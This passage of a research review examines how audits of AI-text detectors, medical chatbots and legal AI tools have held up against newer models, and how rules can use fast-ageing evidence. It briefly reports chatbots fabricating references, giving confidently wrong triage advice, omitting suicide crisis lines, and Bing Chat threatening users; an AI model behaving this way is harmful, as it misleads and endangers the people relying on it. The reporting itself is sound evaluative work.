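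| Test | Human-written texts | Detectors | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2023 | 91 TOEFL essays | Seven, free and commercial | 61% on average |
| Weber-Wulff and colleagues, 2023 | 18 documents, half of them machine-translated | 14, free and commercial | 0% to 50% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | 1,992 passages in six genres | Three commercial | 0% to 2.4%, by detector and genre |
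| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | The same passages | One open-source, trained on GPT-2 text | 31% to 78%, by genre |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 495 passages by published authors | Three commercial | 0%, 0% and 4% |
| Park and colleagues, 2026 | Manuscripts by non-native academics | 13 publicly available | 0% to 100% |

A detector's false positive rate can depend as much on the type of text and the cut-off score as on the software. OpenAI's 2019 tool flagged fewer than 2% of Chambers and Kelley's Reddit posts, but Park and colleagues found that it flagged 93% of the academic manuscripts.

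For the same reason, the good results of 2025 and 2026 do not settle the question Liang's team raised. Jabarian and Imas used no student essays, and Epoch AI used work by well-known writers. Park's team studied non-native writers but tested no commercial detectors and had no native speakers for comparison. A university that wants to know whether a current commercial detector treats its international students fairly would learn more by running it on a few thousand essays that such students wrote before ChatGPT.

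### Why universities still drop detectors

Universities have continued to abandon AI-text detectors while the best products improved. UCLA and UC San Diego decided against using them in 2024, according to Aformeziem. The University of Waterloo in Canada discontinued Turnitin's detector in September 2025, citing unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026. Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, has urged universities to redesign assessments because they can't reliably detect AI use. This concern is as much about missed cheating as about false accusations, so Weber-Wulff's results on edited and paraphrased text are more relevant to it than Liang's findings.

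A plagiarism checker shows the teacher the matching source, so the student can dispute the match, but an AI-text detector gives only a score. Weber-Wulff and colleagues pointed out that a student whom a university accuses on a score alone cannot mount a defence. This objection would apply even to a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it would matter most to the few students whom the detector wrongly flagged.

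Without detection software, teachers rely on their own judgment, which is also fallible. In Gao's test of scientific abstracts, human reviewers wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones as AI-generated, a higher rate than any of the three commercial detectors had in the latest tests. Vanderbilt University advised its teachers to compare a suspicious essay with the student's earlier work, look for invented sources and talk to the student. An invented source is stronger evidence than a change in style because both teacher and student can check whether the source exists. A change in style is particularly weak evidence when the student's English is improving.

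Records of how a student wrote an essay may be more useful. Hao describes research on typing patterns and revision histories, which look different when someone pastes in or retypes a finished text. Aformeziem recommends staged drafts and oral examinations. He accepts that these take more staff time per student, and thinks this is why universities chose detection software.

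## Which findings held when newer systems were tested

Companies have replaced the chatbots of 2023, as they have the detectors, and most of the early scores on medical questions are far too low for current systems. The early audits also found that a question's wording and format change the answer and that wrong answers sound confident, and this evidence has held up better. Hardly any of the audits tested what patients did with the answers. This was their largest gap, and a randomised trial published in 2026 has partly filled it.

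### Accuracy on set questions

GPT-3.5 scored near the pass mark of the US medical licensing exam in early 2023, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, call the scores of current models "nearly perfect". In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, Claude Sonnet 4 diagnosed all ten exam cases correctly, though by the Wilson formula a perfect score on so few cases is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. Even so, the claim that chatbots barely pass medical exams no longer holds.

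Exact repeats of the other 2023 question sets are harder to find. Nobody seems to have given a 2026 model Chen's 104 cancer prompts or Sarraju's 25 heart questions and graded the replies by the original rules, so readers have to infer the improvement on such questions from newer tests.

The best-known test is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), most of the conversations are synthetic, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. A reply earns points for each criterion it meets, such as asking about a missing symptom. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scores the replies. Because a chatbot developer made the test, it is not an audit in the sense used here.

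In OpenAI's first results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3, then one of the company's strongest models, 60%. Most of the 2023 auditors tested GPT-3.5, so the score nearly quadrupled in about two years. These scores are averages, however, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case scores were a third lower and that models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

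OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the newest published scores. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' own tasks.

| Test (score out of 100, adjusted for length) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

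A correct reply loses points for everything useful it leaves out, so a score of 58 does not mean that 42% of the replies were wrong. Longer replies can meet more criteria, so OpenAI now deducts points for length, which makes these figures hard to compare with the 60% of 2025. The company believes the original test is close to a noise ceiling, where inconsistent marking hides any further progress. It corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly.

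OpenAI has also repeated the comparison that made the audit by Ayers and colleagues famous. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher. This is a harder test than the 2023 comparison with short Reddit answers, and unlike in 2023, the raters had not written the study. But OpenAI ran the test itself and does not mention blinding. It also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health replies with a suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it gives no starting rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many faulty replies remain.

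Newer models also do better in outside tests, although they still make errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, covers 150 replies from each of three chatbots to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the 50 high-risk replies from each, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

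*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, also from November 2026, tested four chatbots on 11 questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers were inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, but none were potentially harmful. The researchers found no errors in ChatGPT 5.5's 11 answers, but with so few answers, its true error rate could be as high as 26%.

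*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* also found that accuracy varied by chatbot. ChatGPT 4o chose the same urgency level as physicians for 76.1% of about 1,500 patients, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. A rule that treats all chatbots as one product would not account for differences this large.

The evidence on invented references is less clear. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 made up 47% of its references, and the newest models reportedly make up almost none. Yet *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, from August 2026, reports rates of 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which is unhelpful but safer than inventing them. Whether a chatbot searched the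 web before answering may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5.2 by the time the rosacea study came out.

### What people did with good answers

In nearly all of these tests, researchers wrote the questions and read the answers themselves. Bean and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, tested members of the public instead. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed levels of care, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

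The team then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The Command R+ chatbot searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions that might be relevant. The team collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024.

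When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

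The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the person's first message left out important details. Many people also did not use the right suggestion when they got it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

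The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

One limit of the trial is that participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. Participants also named only 1.33 conditions on average. A shorter list is less likely to include a correct one, so the scoring may explain part of the gap between people and models. It does not as easily explain why the control group did better, since that group answered the same questions.

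The greatest doubt is about the age of the models, which were well over a year old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Newer chatbots may ask more follow-up questions, which would address the first of the two losses. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but could not say whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the strongest public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4).

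The team also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted the result. They gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. In the University of Oxford (2026) announcement, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compared testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

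The Oxford trial weakens the favourable 2023 audits more than the critical ones. Sarraju's team graded 21 of 25 answers as appropriate, but these were ChatGPT's replies to a clinician's clear questions. That result corresponds to the trial's 94.9%, and the figure for patients may be far lower. The audits' warnings hold up better because a wrong cancer treatment in a reply is wrong whoever reads it, although the trial also shows that people often ignore what a chatbot suggests. The trial's control group measured how well people do without a chatbot, which most of the early audits did not.

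Trained users may get better results from the models. HIT Consultant reports that an assistant built on an OpenAI model reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in a live study with Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain. But Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with an LLM did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

### The critical audits of 2026

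Three other audits attracted alarming headlines in early 2026. In one, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each in February 2025, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026).

The team designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. One question asked how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that there are some. This is a fair way to look for weaknesses, and people do ask such questions, but the result doesn't show how often chatbots mislead people in general. Within the test, the chatbots did best on cancer and vaccines, according to Rediff's *Study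 Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026).

The press again changed some of the numbers. Cha, in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*, wrote that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous. But the audit rated 19.6% of all answers highly problematic, which is about two in five of the problematic ones. Cha did note that companies had since updated many of the models. Meta had released a health-focused version on 8 April 2026, six days before the audit appeared.

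*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models during 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The team, based mainly at Mass General Brigham in Boston, led each model through 29 cases from a medical manual in steps, from a list of possible diagnoses to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. Some of the researchers had run a similar audit in 2023, which makes this one of the closest things to a re-test. ChatGPT scored 71.7% overall in the 2023 audit, and the 21 models averaged between 81% and 90%. Listing possible diagnoses was the weakest step in both audits.

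Cha reported that the models "got it wrong 80 per cent of the time". That figure covers only the list of possible diagnoses, for which the model had to select all the correct options, and one omission or one extra option made the whole answer wrong. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸). By contrast, Kanjee's team in 2023 did not penalise wrong entries on GPT-4's lists. Mass General Brigham says that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information.

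The audit's new summary score also looks worse than it is. The team plotted a model's accuracy on the five types of question as a five-sided shape and measured its area as a share of the largest possible one. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅, the score is:

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

The formula multiplies accuracies together, so a model with 80% accuracy on everything scores 0.64. Models that are right 80% to 90% of the time would get roughly the published scores of 0.64 to 0.78, and these scores put the models in almost the same order as plain accuracy does.

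Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, although models designed for reasoning did better than the others. Medical students graded the answers, one student per answer. The 80% figure is therefore weak support for the conclusion that these models should not advise patients unsupervised, though that conclusion may well be right.

The third audit tested ChatGPT Health, a product for patients that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests run from 9 to 11 January, when the product used a version of GPT-5-mini. The researchers wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, such as changing the patient's race or adding a friend who said the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring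 at home to going to the emergency department.

The team reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it advised care that was not urgent enough. Healthcare Brew (2026) and AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* repeated the figure to health professionals. The figure comes from four case descriptions of two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and a dangerous complication of diabetes in five of 32. In a separate set of 128 replies about strokes and three other textbook emergencies, it under-triaged none. The asthma result is a serious fault, but two conditions are too few to calculate a general rate for emergencies.

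*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. With the original prompts, 17% of the models' replies to the four emergency descriptions were under-triaged. When the team rewrote the cases as a patient might, the figure was 50% with free answers and 21% with single-letter answers. All the free answers counted as under-triage had advised same-day care, which the scoring put in the "24–48 hours" category.

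In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to emergency care in four of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The replication therefore shows that the error rate depends heavily on the answer format, as Kung's team had found with exam questions in 2023, but it doesn't show that the chatbots are reliable. Across all 60 descriptions, the six newer models averaged 81.8% with the original prompts, hardly better than the 80.0% for ChatGPT Health.

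The replication did not test how reliably ChatGPT Health shows its banner with a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered their finding on this perhaps the most serious. For a man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the description contained only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal test results. Across 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four. Ayers's team had found in 2022 that ChatGPT gave a crisis line to a suicidal user, but they tested only one such request.

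A chatbot's confidence is no more useful for spotting its errors than it was in 2023. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of replies, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

| Study | Systems | Tested | Published | Replaced by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | 9 February 2026 | Yes; GPT-5 came out in August 2025 |
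| Tiller and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Grok | February 2025 | 14 April 2026 | Mostly |
| Rao and colleagues | 21 models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro | January to December 2025 | 13 April 2026 | Partly; GPT-5.3 Instant came out in March |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 9 to 11 January 2026 | 23 February 2026 | Probably not |

Some faults of the 2023 audits have persisted, especially small samples. *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, from October 2026, used 20 questions and three raters, and only one question tested advice on when to see a professional. The large recent audits are better documented than most early ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues published every prompt and reply, which let another team re-run the test soon afterward and find out how much the format mattered.

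### Legal research

Fewer studies have re-tested the legal findings. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers on about 200 questions of US law. The AI tools scored 74% to 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products but worse at citing good authorities. The tools did much better than the chatbots in Dahl's study, which gave false answers to most questions about case law. The comparison is only rough, because the questions were different and ChatGPT could now search the web.

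About one answer in five was still inaccurate. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the result does not update the 17% and 33% hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found in those companies' tools.

Law, unlike medicine, has an early trial with trained users, which Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported in March 2025. They randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal tool that retrieves documents before answering), or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster and improved the quality of most of their work. Students using o1-preview produced more hallucinations than those without AI, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many. This supports the vendors' claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but not their stronger claim that it eliminates them. Law students can judge a legal answer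 far better than the public can, so the trial provides little evidence about people who represent themselves.

### Verdicts on the early conclusions

In the table, "expired" means that newer systems have made a conclusion out of date, and "untested" means that nobody seems to have repeated the test on comparable current products. The last row is based on the later tests of AI-text detectors described earlier.

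| Early conclusion | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots score near the pass mark on medical exams | Near-perfect scores | Expired |
| A third of replies on cancer treatment depart from guidelines | No repeat of the 104 prompts on a 2026 model | Untested |
| Chatbots make some serious errors on ordinary medical questions | Fewer errors in the best models, but still some unsafe advice in 2026 | Held |
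| Wording and format change the answer | Fraile Navarro and colleagues found large effects | Held |
| Wrong answers sound convincing | High confidence in all 23 missed psychiatric emergencies | Held |
| Chatbots are weak at listing possible diagnoses | Still the weakest step for Rao and colleagues, but under very strict scoring | Weakened |
| Raters prefer chatbots' replies to physicians' | Same result in OpenAI's own 2026 test | Held |
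| Good answers will help the patients who read them | No benefit over usual sources for Bean and colleagues, using 2024 models | Weakened |
| ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a crisis line | Banner appeared for four of 14 descriptions | Weakened |
| Chatbots invent about half of their references | From almost none to more than half, depending on the product and test | Weakened |
| General chatbots get most questions about case law wrong | ChatGPT with web search was about 80% accurate on other legal questions | Expired |
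| Lexis and Westlaw AI tools hallucinate in 17% to 33% of answers | Neither company took part in the 2025 comparison | Untested |
| Detectors flag most essays by non-native writers | Leading commercial tools rarely flag published human writing, but few tests use students' essays | Weakened |

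## How rules can use evidence that ages quickly

By the time an evaluation of a chatbot is published, the chatbot's maker has usually released a newer model. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) examined 1,845 evaluations of language models published from 2023 to 2026 and dated each by the newest model it tested. Among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. The findings may still hold for the successor, since it isn't always better at the task, but rule-makers can't assume that they do.

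In medicine, the average gap between a model's release and the publication of a study on it grew from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026 (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*). The most rigorous studies were among the furthest behind. The median randomised trial tested a model 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint.

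### Where the time goes

Much of the delay occurs before peer review begins. Gabashvili examined journal articles that had usable dates and were published after a successor model's release. For 80.6% of them, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript, so even instant peer review would have allowed at most one in five to appear before the successor.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues think trials lag mainly because researchers choose old models. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies. This evidence is weaker than it looks because that comparison included only 22 trials. Developers could also have discontinued some families while trials were running, which would make slow research look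 like a poor choice of model.

One sensible proposal is to design trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. Such a trial needs enough patients for each version. Otherwise, its result is an average across several products.

A superseded model often remains available for a while. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. Only 2.9% were of models already withdrawn at publication, but 42% were of models that had been withdrawn or were due to be withdrawn within two years. Where there was a retirement date, it fell a median of 538 days after publication, so another team typically has about a year and a half to repeat a test on the same model.

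Chen's cancer treatment audit tested a GPT-3.5 version that OpenAI had planned to withdraw on 13 September 2023, twenty days after the paper came out. The company postponed the withdrawal after feedback from users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the final shutdown date as 13 September 2024.

### One audit and one ethics opinion

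Magesh and colleagues' audit of legal research tools is a good case for tracing the sequence of events, because the dates of the tests, the rule and the model's retirement are all on record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2024 | The team registers its questions and begins testing |
| 22 April 2024 | It finishes testing Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | It releases the first results |
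| 23 to 27 May 2024 | It tests Westlaw's tool |
| 3 June 2024 | It dates the revised manuscript |
| 29 July 2024 | The American Bar Association cites the manuscript in Formal Opinion 512 |
| 23 April 2025 | A journal publishes the audit |
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of the GPT-4 version in the audit |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of that version |

The bar association's committee was able to issue its opinion nine weeks after the last query only because it accepted a preprint. If it had waited for the journal, the opinion would have come out almost nine months later, with figures about a year old.

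The opinion stayed the same while the evidence aged. The GPT-4 version used as the comparison for the legal tools, which hallucinated in 43% of its answers, was due to be retired 27 months after the opinion. Readers can identify that version because the team recorded its full name, but for the legal tools they mostly have to rely on the test dates. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* advises caution with the study in 2026 because it seems to cover older versions of the products. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) still gives the original rates but dates the tests to May 2024.

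The age of the figures affects some parts of the opinion more than others. The duty to check a court filing would still apply if the error rate fell to 2% or rose to 50%. But the permission to check less when using legal tools depends on those tools being fairly reliable and staying that way.

### Whether to wait for proof

There is a wider dispute about how much proof a government should want before it acts. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued for "evidence-based AI policy". They wrote that if policymakers choose measures that commit them heavily, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The argument assumes that rules are costly and that a mistaken one may do nothing useful or prevent something good. Its supporters therefore want evidence of marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already cause. The Oxford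 trial measured something like this when it compared chatbot users with people using their normal sources.

In the meantime, supporters of this view want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. They also like the idea of agreeing in advance which result would trigger which response. People who disagree about how likely a harm is could then still agree on what to do if it appears.

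In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of proof favours the companies that hold the data. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for or taken money from the companies concerned. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

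Casper and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of knowledge can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced systems, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

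The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's side can reply that it asked for strong proof only for highly committal measures, which Casper's side agrees may sometimes wait, and that it also wants companies to disclose more. It can add that paperwork is a burden and that reports don't serve as evidence if nobody reads them. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They argue that if the reports later lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people.

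Their best point against the 2024 article is that its milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, so a government could wait for them indefinitely. They also found that five of its 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Several of the authors have since declared such ties in print. The ties are a reason to ask who gains from a delay, though they do not make the argument wrong.

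The chatbot audits give some support to each side. Doctors could find wrong cancer treatments in chatbot answers without OpenAI's help, so it was reasonable to ask for evidence on that subject, and it arrived within months. But outsiders could not see how safeguards held up in long conversations about suicide over months of private use. A legislature that insisted on published audits before acting on that risk would have been waiting for studies that outsiders were poorly placed to do. Casper's argument seems right for harms of that kind, at least for reporting duties.

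### Tools for keeping rules current

One option is a review that researchers can update without starting again. Bin Tareaf and colleagues deposited the code for their whole survey of 11,628 papers, from search to analysis, so others can regenerate it as new papers appear. But an updated review is only as current as the studies in it. Their survey also relies on titles and abstracts to date models, so it can't measure the lag for a paper that names its model only in the main text.

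Repeating an audit on a schedule keeps its findings closer to the current product. Utah's law on mental health chatbots encourages this by offering a legal defence to companies that test regularly, although the companies do the testing themselves. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, which is long enough to run the same questions on the old version and its replacement, but it may give only two weeks for previews. Auditors should also keep their questions and scoring somewhere the company doesn't control, since OpenAI scheduled its own platform for running such tests to shut down in November 2026. A fixed set of questions also becomes less useful over time, because the questions may be in newer models' training data or the models may all score near the top.

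Outside testers need access to a tool and sometimes legal protection. Magesh's team at first could not get access to Westlaw's tool. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid the methods researchers use to get around a model's safeguards, so a tester risks a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies will not punish research done in good faith. US law already has similar protections for people who look for security flaws. But a safe harbour would not oblige a company to give anyone access, and a company that grants access on request knows who is testing.

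Incident reports can reveal harms that no auditor thought to test for. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a duty on developers to report serious incidents. No common standard yet defines what counts as an incident or who must report it. Like the count of court cases with invented citations, the number of reports also doesn't account for how much people use the product, so it can rise even if the product has not got worse.

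An expiry clause forces legislators to look at a rule again. Utah's general AI law of 2024 was due to lapse after a year, but legislators extended it to July 2027. This shows the main weakness of such clauses, which is that extending a law is easier than reconsidering it. A promise to review, such as the one WHO made for its 2024 guidance, is weaker still, because the old text stands if nobody carries out the review.

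Local testing avoids the publication delay because a hospital can test the version it is about to use. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, a multicentre study, found that results on the harder tasks seemed to depend on each centre's terminology and report structure. Newer models did better on average, but they varied too much for release date to be a reliable sign of quality. The study recommends that each institution test models on its own reports, consider staying on the version it has tested, and test again before upgrading.

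Freezing a model works best when it is open-weight, because anyone can download and keep a copy. A hospital that rents a commercial model loses access when the company retires it. Wolfrath and colleagues found that commercial models made up 77.7% of the model mentions in the papers they reviewed. Small clinics may also lack the staff to run a proper test.

### An error rate or a duty

Most journals and courts have used the remaining tool, a rule that makes someone responsible for the result without specifying an error rate. Its strengths and weaknesses are easiest to see by comparing it with a rule that specifies one.

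Suppose a hospital sends patients 10,000 AI-drafted messages a month. Under a threshold rule, it may send them without a clinician reading them if the software made errors in fewer than 2% of drafts at its last annual test. Under a duty to check, a clinician spends half a minute reading each draft, which takes 83 hours a month, and catches 80% of the errors. The catch rate is a guess, since the studies of drafted replies did not measure it. The software had a 1% error rate when the hospital tested it, but the vendor has since changed it.

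| True error rate | Errors sent per month, threshold rule | Errors sent per month, duty to check | Reading time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as tested | 100 | 20 | About 1 hour |
| 4%, after a bad update | 400 | 80 | About 16 minutes |
| 0.1%, after a good update | 10 | 2 | About 10 hours |

The threshold rule saves work when systems improve, because nobody spends 83 hours looking for ten errors. However, products that failed the last test stay banned until someone tests the better version. When a system gets worse, the rule fails without anyone noticing. If the bad update arrives a month after the annual test, the hospital sends 3,300 extra errors before the next test while formally complying with the rule.

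The duty to check limits the damage from a bad update even if no one knows the update happened. But as systems improve, clinicians spend more time checking for each error they find, and they may stop reading carefully. If a long run of good drafts lowered the catch rate from 80% to 20%, a bad update would let through 320 errors a month, nearly as many as under the threshold rule. A duty to check therefore needs occasional tests, such as the deliberately wrong drafts that Anthony Cohn suggested.

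New evidence can change what a duty requires without changing its wording. In its January 2025 letter on discrimination in health care, the HHS Office for Civil Rights asks for "reasonable efforts" and sets no error rate. In judging those efforts, the office may consider what information was available when the hospital used the tool, so a new audit can raise the standard on the day it comes out. The office may also expect more of a large hospital than of a small practice. The drawback is that a hospital can't be sure beforehand that its efforts will count as reasonable. The duty also depends on somebody continuing to publish audits, which the rule does not ensure.

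A rule-maker could combine the two by keeping clinicians' duty to read every draft and relaxing it only for a named version that has passed a recent local test. The full duty would return whenever the vendor changed the model. This would work with a dated version, which a hospital can identify and whose retirement the company announces, but not with a product that the vendor changes without notice, because the hospital would not know that its exemption had ended.
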